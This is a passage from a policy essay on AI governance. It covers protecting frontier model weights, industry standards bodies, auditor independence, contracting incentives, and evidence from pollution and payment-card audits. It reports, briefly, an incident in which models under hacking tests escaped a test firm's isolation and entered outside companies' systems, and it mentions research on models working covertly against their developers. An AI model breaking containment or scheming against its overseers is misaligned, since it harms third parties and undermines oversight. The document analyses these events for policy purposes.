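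Neither the plan nor the accord has much to do with the theft of model weights. Bloomberg describes a plan to vet models, and the "cybersecurity risks" in its account are attacks that someone might carry out with a model. The accord's December milestones include containment controls, which keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, but the White House announced no milestone for protecting the weights from theft.

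### A standards authority without the government

Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun discussing a standards body on their own, as The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported on 13 September. The talks started before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on the record, two days after The Information's report, that it was working with the other two.

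On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to act without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had provisionally named the organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Almost everything public about SAFA comes from this one article and its anonymous sources. Stan, who summarised the article for another outlet, notes that her publication had not verified it.

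Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the work that SAFA would do: support the outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. SAFA would therefore write and revise standards and leave much of the checking to others. Setting auditors' qualifications would also give it control over accreditation, the formal decision that an assessor is competent and allowed to assess.

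The companies modeled SAFA on FINRA, but SAFA would answer to no agency, which would make it an industry consortium. FINRA can discipline a brokerage firm because federal law and the SEC back its authority. SAFA would have only the powers its members agreed to, and Stan reports that nobody has said what those would be.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft. Li writes that SAFA is supposed to have more power than the Forum to carry out its decisions and might take part directly in testing. A person who had worked with the Forum was unconvinced, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

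SAFA's coverage is also unclear. According to Li, the companies do not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, but could include them later if their models reached the threshold. SAFA itself would set that threshold, and some people in the industry fear that this would let three leading companies write the rules their competitors operate under. Meta rejects the idea. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, with no public or private body in charge.

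By early December 2026 the three companies appear not to have announced a launch, named a board or published a charter. The September reports named people under consideration, including two former White House technology officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, for chief executive, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice for chair. ETV Bharat says the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but Li says nobody had formally contacted some of the people named.

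SAFA has more room than the Hassabis plan to address the security of weights and data, but it has not committed to doing so. Incident reports could cover break-ins as well as model misbehavior. Developers' voluntary commitments also include security promises, such as Anthropic's rule on multi-party authorization. If SAFA defined what counts as meeting that promise, it would be writing a security standard. But it could equally limit itself to the commitments about testing, and without a charter, outsiders can't tell which it will do.

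### Why a test of the model does not protect the weights

Testing models and protecting them from theft are both called "safety" and "security", and both require outsiders to examine a developer. Test results can also show how well a model needs to be guarded. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), mentions that Google strengthened its security after finding that a version of Gemini was close to being able to help people carry out damaging cyberattacks. Even so, a body designed to test models would be poorly suited to setting rules for preventing theft.

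Under the Hassabis plan, a developer shares a model with the testers shortly before release. If a developer finished training a model in March and planned to release it in September, the testers might first see it in August. By then the weights would have existed for five months, and the checkpoints saved during training for longer. A thief could have taken them at any time. The testers would never see a model that the developer kept for its own use.

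The threshold causes a similar problem, because a developer learns a model's benchmark score only after training it, but the walls, chips and isolated networks that protect the weights have to be in place before training starts. Mitch and colleagues instead outline risk tiers based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer knows roughly how much it will use when it plans the training run, so it can find out which rules will apply in time to build for them.

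Open models also need different treatment. Testing them for dangerous abilities makes sense, but it has to happen before release because nobody can recall published weights. Protecting the weights is pointless once the developer has published them, though the developer may still have research secrets and user data to guard. Rules on protecting weights therefore have to apply to a different set of companies from rules on testing.

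Blocking a model's release does not protect against theft, because a thief can run the model without approval. The useful penalties are those imposed before release, such as an order to repair a system or to stop training until the repair is done, and a body that can only approve or refuse a release cannot impose them.

### What RAND's study proposes

Mitch and colleagues directly address how to protect AI developers. They compared rules requiring companies to protect sensitive data and facilities in other American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. Between January and March 2025, they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. From this research they drew up three compliance regimes for AI developers and a looser fourth approach.

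| Approach | Who leads on standards | Who checks | Main sanction | Security achieved, in the study's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | Government, with inspections and its own simulated attacks | Penalties, or suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The White House budget office and the federal purchasing agency | An outside assessor | Loss of permission to sell to the government | Medium |
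| Industry certification | A consortium with committees for standards, disputes and compliance | An outside assessor, whose audit a committee reviews | Public loss of the certificate | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer, with shared work on standards | No common assessor | Only market pressure | Low |

According to the study, the best approach depends on how dangerous the decision-maker thinks advanced AI could become. Someone who thinks it could cause a catastrophe has reason to choose government enforcement, which covers every developer of high-risk models and has the best chance of stopping attacks by states. Someone who expects less harm may prefer an approach that costs developers less.

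An industry consortium does badly on this scale because membership is voluntary, so it is tempted to weaken any requirement that might drive developers away. Mitch and colleagues see an advantage in industry leadership, because developers know which controls are practical and may follow rules they helped write more faithfully than rules imposed on them. This advantage matters most at the lower security levels, since the cost of SL5 would give members a strong reason to leave.

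If the government made security a condition of federal sales, a developer that found the rules too expensive could give up its government customers. This approach therefore works best on companies that depend on those customers.

These ratings are informed judgements. Nobody has tried any of the regimes on AI developers, and Mitch and colleagues warn that political compromise shaped some features of the older ones, so they do not offer them as models. They also say their list is incomplete. It omits a charity-funded institute and the form that Hassabis and the White House plan favoured, a self-regulatory organisation under a government agency. Such an organisation could in principle combine the industry's knowledge with compulsory membership. The North American electricity industry, one of the study's cases, already shares oversight of its security standards with the government.

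Outside assessors do the checking in two of the three compliance regimes. The study therefore offers some support for making one body responsible for the standard and having contracted firms examine the developers. The government carries out its own attacks on the developers' defences only in the strictest regime.

The study also identifies help that a private body could not provide by itself. Government teams can imitate foreign intelligence services when they test a developer's defences, and government vetting programmes could screen its staff. The government also holds intelligence on what attackers are planning. Any new body aiming for the upper security levels, whoever founded it, would need an arrangement with the agencies that have these capabilities.

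### Whether to build on CAISI

The new institute in RAND's strictest regime would be part of the Commerce Department, which already contains CAISI. Congress could expand CAISI instead of creating a separate institute.

That would save time, because CAISI already tests frontier models. Axios reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. CAISI has also contributed to NIST's security analysis of AI data centres, and no other candidate has experience of both testing models and writing security guidance. It is publicly funded, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it examines.

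Members of the SAFA working group disagree about how much to rely on CAISI. Asianet Newsable reports that some of them think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run further tests alongside it. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry also doubt CAISI's technical expertise. These complaints come partly from companies that would gain influence if a body of their own did the testing, but a shortage of money and staff would be a problem no matter who raised it. It is also the easiest weakness to fix, since Congress could increase CAISI's budget.

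CAISI's legal position is a deeper problem. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. Because no statute gave it a mandate or powers, it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or open a data centre to inspectors, and a new administration can redirect it. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and that June the department renamed it and changed its mission. Developers who are being asked to spend years on buildings and chips have little reason to trust guidance from an office whose leadership and purpose can change with an election.

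CAISI's links to developers raise a different concern. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to Asianet Newsable, which also lists him as a possible scientific adviser to SAFA. One person could have roles at the government's testing centre, a developer it tests and the industry's own standards body. Few people understand frontier models well enough to do this work, so a new organisation would probably recruit from the same group. It would need rules on outside roles as much as CAISI does.

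The case for having CAISI write the rules for protecting weights is stronger than the case for having it enforce them. If CAISI could punish developers, they might tell its staff less about how their systems work. RAND's strictest regime partly separates the two roles. Its requirements would draw on NIST standards, while the new institute would have the legal power to inspect and penalise developers.

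## Contracting the work to existing providers

Developers can hire outsiders for much of this work without waiting for Congress or the industry to create a new body. Security firms, auditors and research institutes already sell help with building and testing defences and drafting rules, and several work for the leading AI developers.

### What is for sale

An embedded security team, like the one Nuño Sempere suggested in 2021, builds the client's defences, so it is badly placed to judge them.

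Penetration testers try to break in. They hunt for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses into a working attack, which the client then repairs.

A certification auditor checks a client against published requirements. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit results in a certificate, while a SOC 2 audit results in an accounting firm's report on the client's controls. Private assessors also certify companies under Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for basic defences.

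Specialist AI testing firms examine the models. Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, gets access to unreleased models and looks for ways people could misuse them. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* puts Irregular's staff at about 35 and its 2025 value at $450 million.

Research institutes such as RAND study the threat and draft standards, including the planned text for SL3.

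| Provider | Writing | Revising | Checking | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team | Drafts the client's internal rules | Updates them while the contract lasts | Can check only its own work | Acts only with the client's permission |
| Penetration tester | Rarely | Findings may prompt a change | Attacks the defences | None |
| Certification auditor | Applies someone else's text | Rarely | Compares evidence with the text | Can refuse a certificate |
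| AI testing firm | Designs its own tests | Updates its own tests | Examines models more than buildings or networks | None |
| Research institute | Drafts texts for others to adopt | Depends on further funding | Rarely | None |

Checking whether a developer meets a standard is the easiest task to contract out. A client can also hire a firm to draft a standard, but developers don't have to follow it until someone with authority adopts it. Revising the standard is harder to contract out because the drafting contract usually ends when the client accepts the text, and nobody then has to watch for new attacks. Clients seldom contract out enforcement. A developer has little reason to pay a firm to punish it, and a firm that refuses a certificate cannot stop the developer from training its next model.

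### What a contract leaves out

Even checking is hard to contract out well. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when a government should hire a contractor instead of using its own employees. Their main example was prisons. A contract can specify the number of beds and the meals, but it cannot describe every situation in which a guard might use force. A contractor paid a fixed price can hire cheaper guards and keep the savings, while the prisoners suffer the effects.

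In their model, a provider puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but does damage worth *b*(*e*), and the improvements are worth *β*(*i*). The best result for everyone together comes from maximising

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A contractor controls its own operations, so it can cut costs without asking and keep everything it saves. To earn anything from an improvement that the contract does not mention, it has to negotiate a higher price, and the model assumes that it gets half the gain. The contractor therefore maximises

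*c*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)/2 − *e* − *i*

The damage *b* does not enter the contractor's payoff, so the contractor cuts costs too much. It also makes too few improvements, because it receives only half the benefit. An employee needs the employer's approval for either kind of change and so cannot profit from a harmful cut. But the employer may be able to use the employee's ideas without the employee, which leaves the employee with a smaller share of any gain than the contractor gets. Employees therefore do less damage but also come up with fewer improvements. Contracting works best where the contract can prevent harmful cuts, or where new ideas matter a lot.

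Suppose a developer pays a firm $400,000 to test its rule that two people must approve any copying of the model's weights. The contract names the systems to be tested and requires two certified testers for eight weeks, followed by a written report. The most valuable part of the job is looking for a bypass that nobody has thought of, but the contract cannot specify that. If the testers find nothing, the developer cannot tell whether the system is secure or the testers missed something.

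Suppose the firm replaces its senior testers with automated checks for the last two weeks. It saves $50,000, but the chance of missing a serious bypass rises by five percentage points. If a missed bypass costs the client $10 million on average, the client's expected loss rises by $500,000, ten times what the firm saves. The firm might also pass up useful inventions. If a new test for compressed copies of the weights would cost $120,000 to develop and be worth $200,000 to the client, a firm that expects to receive half that value will not develop it.

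Reputation limits this behaviour, since a firm that misses an obvious flaw may lose clients when someone else finds it. A developer can also hire a second firm to repeat part of the test, or pay a reward for each flaw found, as bug bounty programmes do. Rewards make part of the test's quality measurable, but they suit penetration testers better than auditors, whose pay should not depend on what they conclude.

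These remedies depend on the client wanting a thorough test. A developer that mainly wants a clean report to show its customers may be content with a cheap test. The contractor and the developer then both gain, and the people whom a stolen AI model would harm bear the loss. In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, a government buys on the public's behalf, so the model probably understates the problem when the buyer is the company being examined.

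### When the threat changes every year

A contract reflects the attacks known when it is signed. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Over time, more of the useful work falls outside the contract's terms, and a firm that sticks to those terms can do more damage.

But new tests also become more valuable when the threat changes quickly, and in the model a contractor has more reason than an employee to invent them. The theory therefore does not imply that such a threat always favours a standing body's own staff. The better choice depends on which part of the defence is being checked. A contract can specify almost completely how to measure the cap on outgoing data, and that measurement stays the same when attackers improve. It can specify much less about how to search for new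 ways around the cap.

Buyers can sign shorter contracts or require frequent retests. AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) now offer SOC 2 examinations together with AIUC's certification, AIUC-1, which includes quarterly technical tests. But a firm that may lose its client in three months has little reason to learn how the client's systems work.

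A contract could instead run for several years and require the firm to use the current edition of an outside standard. Revising the standard would then update every such contract at once, without a new price negotiation if the extra work was modest. Someone would have to keep the standard current, which contractors seldom do. Contractors would therefore check better if a standing organisation maintained the standard.

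### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the most detailed account of what such checking could involve. Its 48 contributors, led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, define an audit as a review in which an outside party with deep access to non-public information verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. For the two-person rule, the auditor would check whether anyone had made a copy alone and assess whether two approvals were enough.

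Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a developer might protect its public product with strong logins and usage limits but keep its model weights in poorly secured storage. They note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. Unlike RAND's security levels, which measure the strength of a developer's defences, AALs measure the depth of the audit. A thorough audit could therefore establish with great confidence that a developer's security was poor.

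| Level | Usual length | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, written company statements and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, security documents, past incidents and staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample, or long-running concealment |
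| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Unknown methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor checking the two-person rule would mostly have to accept the developer's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare a sample of approvals with the copies that exist. At AAL-3, the auditor could search any system for undisclosed copies. An AAL-4 auditor would also test whether the developer could have falsified the logs.

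Brundage and colleagues estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a model or building an SL5 data centre, so secrecy and a shortage of suitable auditors may be more serious obstacles than price.

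In January 2026, only AAL-1 had been tried in practice. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and the higher levels in 2027, if companies and funders invested soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Meeting that minimum would give little assurance against theft, because an auditor with access to a model's interface and a few documents would be unlikely to find a bypass in the system that stores the weights, particularly one the developer did not know about.

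Their plan relies on contractors, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for specialist subcontractors. If the developer hires its penetration testers separately, the lead auditor should still see their findings. Several contributors work for organisations that could sell audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have an interest in a larger market. Even so, they propose that governments set minimum requirements for auditors and that a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board discipline them.

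### The White House accord

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies promised audits without this surrounding structure. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results.

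Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". The agreement has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies.

The 3 December meeting set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the auditor and 31 January 2027 for the minimum internal standards. According to CNA, each company is also to form its internal team by the end of December and announce how it will introduce its containment controls. The board committee should meet by 31 January to review compliance, but the companies will only "aim" for that date.

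Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells security and AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm would benefit from stricter requirements, but people without that interest found similar gaps. In *US AI accord*, Kumari notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

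OpenAI's arrangements show how much the accord's wording allows. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, saying the work supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will study whether models could work covertly against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors may receive source code, training data and saved checkpoints where their work requires them.

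This is deeper access than an AAL-1 auditor would usually get. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks OpenAI may be meeting the accord. He argues that the agreements still fall short of Sam Altman's promise on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. None of the four projects, as ITPro describes them, tests whether someone could steal the weights. OpenAI could therefore have capable auditors in its offices without getting an outside opinion on its protection against theft.

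### Auditing before the standards exist

Under the December timetable, the auditor arrives a month before the minimum internal standards are due. Common standards may take longer. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop them, but have set no public deadline. Brundage and colleagues also found no generally accepted auditing criteria for frontier AI detailed enough to use.

The accord provides a partial answer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as saying that the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". Until there is a common standard, each developer decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer intends to require two approvals for manual copies of its model weights but none for nightly backups, the auditor could find that the control works as intended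 even though the weights would still be easy to copy.

An audit against the developer's own rules could still expose broken promises. If a company claims that no one person can copy its weights and a tester working alone does so, the auditor can report a failure without an industry standard.

The auditor could also use an existing standard. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 cover ordinary security management, but an auditor would have to add checks for features such as training clusters and checkpoints. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of AI agents, which are useful to a company buying an agent but do not show whether the developer's data centre is secure. The draft SL5 standard is much more relevant. An auditor could list where a developer falls short of it, but it is a preliminary draft with some values left blank, so it is a poor basis for declaring that the developer has passed.

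A developer that wants help writing the missing standards should buy it from a firm other than its new auditor. An auditor hired in December would be an obvious source of advice in January, but it might then have to assess that advice in February. Desai warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped to design the controls under review.

The safest first audit would focus on facts that any later standard is likely to require. The auditor could count the copies of the model weights, find out how many people can make one, and try to move data past the limits the developer claims to enforce. The report should state which criteria the auditor used, where they came from, and what the auditor did not examine. Readers could then check the facts against a better standard once one exists.

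Writing that common standard carries a legal risk for the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that their meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Cautious lawyers might therefore keep the meetings to general principles, which would leave each auditor to choose the details.

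### Illinois and California

State laws make parts of this arrangement less voluntary. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 create a process for validating the auditors. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent evaluation by third parties.

The two states address different weaknesses in the accord. Illinois gives developers a legal reason to be audited, while California's process could help a buyer tell a competent auditor from a firm that only calls itself one. Their effect on the security of model weights will depend on the criteria that auditors apply. A legal duty to hire a validated auditor does not by itself limit how many people may copy a model or how fast data can leave a server.

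### One supplier and four clients

When several developers use the same provider, one fault can affect several of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all hired Irregular to test their models' hacking abilities. In 2026, a fault in the firm's test set-up let models reach the internet, and models from more than one client entered the systems of outside companies. These incidents were failures to contain models, and nobody stole weights.

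Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the incidents occurred during tests in May and that the four developers disclosed them one at a time over seven weeks, so the public heard about them as separate events. Irregular later confirmed that they had a single cause. Constantin therefore treats the affair mainly as a failure to manage a supplier, rather than as four developers independently losing control of their models.

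The firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he said staff had misunderstood how to set up the isolation for these tests, and that the models had not broken through it. He called the fix "very straightforward" and said the firm had made it the same day. Lahav also argued that some tests need controlled access to realistic online environments, and Britain's AI Security Institute shares this view. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with the firm.

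Irregular says it told the developers in late July, about two months after the tests. The same-day repair does not explain that delay. Globes reports that Anthropic found the problem first, while analysing its own data, and then alerted Irregular. When a reporter asked in early August whether other clients were affected, the firm declined to answer (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its own case six weeks later.

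The affair resembles the problem that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described, because a client cannot easily see whether a busy contractor checks its set-up carefully before every test. But the contracts are not public and Lahav has disclosed few technical details, so there is no good evidence that Irregular skipped checks to save money. OpenAI and Anthropic both described a misunderstanding with the firm. Their contracts could have required one named person on each side to confirm that the set-up was isolated before a model started work.

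When developers share a testing firm, a fault is much more likely to affect all of them at once, though the average number affected changes less. Suppose, for illustration, that each testing firm has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault in a year, and that a fault affects all its clients. If four developers use four unconnected firms, there is about an 18.5 percent chance that at least one developer is affected, but only about a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four are. If they share one firm, both chances are 5 percent. The expected number of affected developers is 0.2 in either case.

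A shared supplier can also warn its other clients when one of them finds a problem. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular after Anthropic had raised the alarm. If the developers had used four separate firms, Anthropic's discovery might not have gone beyond Anthropic and its own tester. Developers could keep more of this benefit, and reduce the risk of a common failure, by using several firms and requiring each by contract to report serious faults to the others' clients.

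A single new body that ran every test itself would have the same weakness as a shared contractor. Outsiders would need to inspect the new body's test systems, and developers would still need to monitor their own models during its tests.

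## Who pays the assessor, and what that does to independence

An assessor can depend on the company it examines for its fee, its appointment, its staff's next jobs and the information it needs. Each of these requires a separate kind of independence.

An assessor has *independence of money* if its income does not depend on the company or on what it finds there. It has *independence of appointment* if the company cannot choose, renew or dismiss it. Individual staff have *independence of career* if they neither hold another role with the company nor hope for a job there. The assessor has *independence of information* if it decides what to examine and can report its findings without the company's permission.

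An organisation can have one kind of independence and lack another. A research institute funded by donations has independence of money, but if developers decide which systems it may see, it lacks independence of information. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how assessors who need a developer's cooperation to get access to its next model may feel pressure to soften a finding about the current one, even if the developer pays them no fee. A salaried government inspector with a legal right to enter any data centre has independence of money, appointment and information, but may still hope for a better-paid job with the developer.

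### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that assessors' reports depend on how they are appointed and paid comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost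 about 40,000 rupees ($800) at a textile plant, the most common type. Many auditors evidently reported some readings they had not taken.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

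Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would not attract attention.

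Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings under the old system and roughly 5 percent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution when a plant was not their paying client, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the researchers' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. Part of the measured reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it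 shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

The regulator's enforcement probably explains this pattern, because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

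Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because without random assignment auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency, and without repeat visits a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors for accuracy, since the pollution they reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began.

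### How far the result carries over to AI security

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market of this kind, but they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI development differs from the sector they studied in several ways that matter.

A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. Parts of a security audit can be repeated in the same way, such as counting the copies of a model's weights or measuring how fast data can leave a server. But two honest teams looking for an unknown way around the two-person rule may get different results because one of them had a lucky idea. If the second team finds a bypass, that does not prove the first was lenient, and a bonus for accuracy would partly reward luck.

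Planted flaws could help test assessors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A standard-setter could arrange with one or two of a developer's staff to hide ten weaknesses in a copy of the developer's system. An assessor that reported only two would have to explain why it had not reported the other eight. But the method needs the developer's help, and a developer that wanted a good report could tip off the assessor.

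Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the sample in the first year, whereas only six companies signed the White House accord. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the specialist organisations evaluating frontier AI employed a few hundred people in total. When the list of assessors is short, a random choice is easier to predict and each assessor matters more. Learning a developer's systems also takes much longer than a day's visit to a textile mill. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where starting with a new client takes a lot of work.

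AI assessors may also be more honest to begin with than Gujarat's auditors were. Plants in Gujarat often paid less for an audit than it cost to perform, so there was much false reporting to remove. An assessor that cares about AI safety and charges a realistic fee may already report honestly, in which case changing who pays would help less. The comparison within audit firms transfers best to AI, because choosing a reputable assessor is not enough if it reports differently when the company it examines is also its client.

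### What honesty can cost an assessor

Suppose a client is worth $10 million in profit to an assessor over five years, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Being honest then costs the assessor an expected $4 million. If a lenient report has a 5 percent chance of being found out, an assessor that cares only about money will write one unless the penalty for being caught is more than $80 million, because 5 percent of $80 million is $4 million.

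In general, let *V* be the value of the client, *r* the rise in the chance of losing it after a harsh report, and *q* the chance that someone discovers leniency. The penalty *P* has to satisfy

*P* > *rV* / *q*

The next table shows how the remedies tried in Gujarat would change the result. The second row assumes that someone rechecks a fifth of all reports and that a recheck always exposes leniency. The third assumes that the client cannot easily replace its assessor, so a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by only 5 percentage points.

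| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the assessor, few rechecks | $4 million | 5% | $80 million |
| Client chooses the assessor, a fifth of reports rechecked | $4 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Client can hardly replace the assessor, few rechecks | $0.5 million | 5% | $10 million |
| Client can hardly replace the assessor, a fifth of reports rechecked | $0.5 million | 20% | $2.5 million |

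A small assessor could not pay an $80 million fine. Apollo Research, for example, had roughly 15 to 20 staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. Once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a firm, making it larger does not deter the firm any more.

Loss of accreditation is a more realistic threat, and its force depends on how much other business the assessor has. If a firm with *n* clients of equal value would lose them all, the penalty is *nV*, which is large enough when *n* > *r*/*q*. With the original figures, the firm needs more than eight clients. The accord has too few companies to meet that threshold, so an assessor that works only for the signatories would have too little to lose. If a fifth of all reports were rechecked, more than two clients would be enough.

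The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many assessors honest without any penalty. But assessors can also be biased without intending it. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### Payment cards

The payment card industry has used client-paid security assessors for years. The big card companies created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) for businesses that accept cards (opening statement, U.S. House of Representatives hearing, 2014). It has 12 main requirements and hundreds of related controls. A large merchant or payment processor picks a qualified security assessor, pays for a yearly inspection, and sends the report to its bank or the card companies.

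Several companies passed an inspection and then suffered large thefts. Electronic Payments International reported that Heartland Payment Systems, the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States, passed in April 2008 and announced a breach on 20 January 2009. Heartland and RBS WorldPay were both on Visa's list of compliant companies when thieves broke in, according to Finextra's *Visa pulls Heartland and RBS WorldPay from PCI DSS compliance list*.

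The gap between certification and theft was even shorter at the retailer Target. John Mulligan, its chief financial officer, told the Senate that the security firm Trustwave had certified Target on 20 September 2013 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). The theft affected people who shopped there from 27 November, 68 days later. An intruder used a login stolen from one of Target's suppliers to put malicious software on the cash registers, and took the details of about 40 million cards.

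The card industry replies that none of these companies really met the standard when thieves broke in. Dissent (2009), in *Pointer*, quotes Visa's claim that nobody had found a breached company to be "compliant at the time of the breach". Verizon, a telecoms company that investigates breaches, later reported the same result for ten years of its own cases, according to IT Business Edge's *Report Finds Companies Remain Lax with PCI Compliance*.

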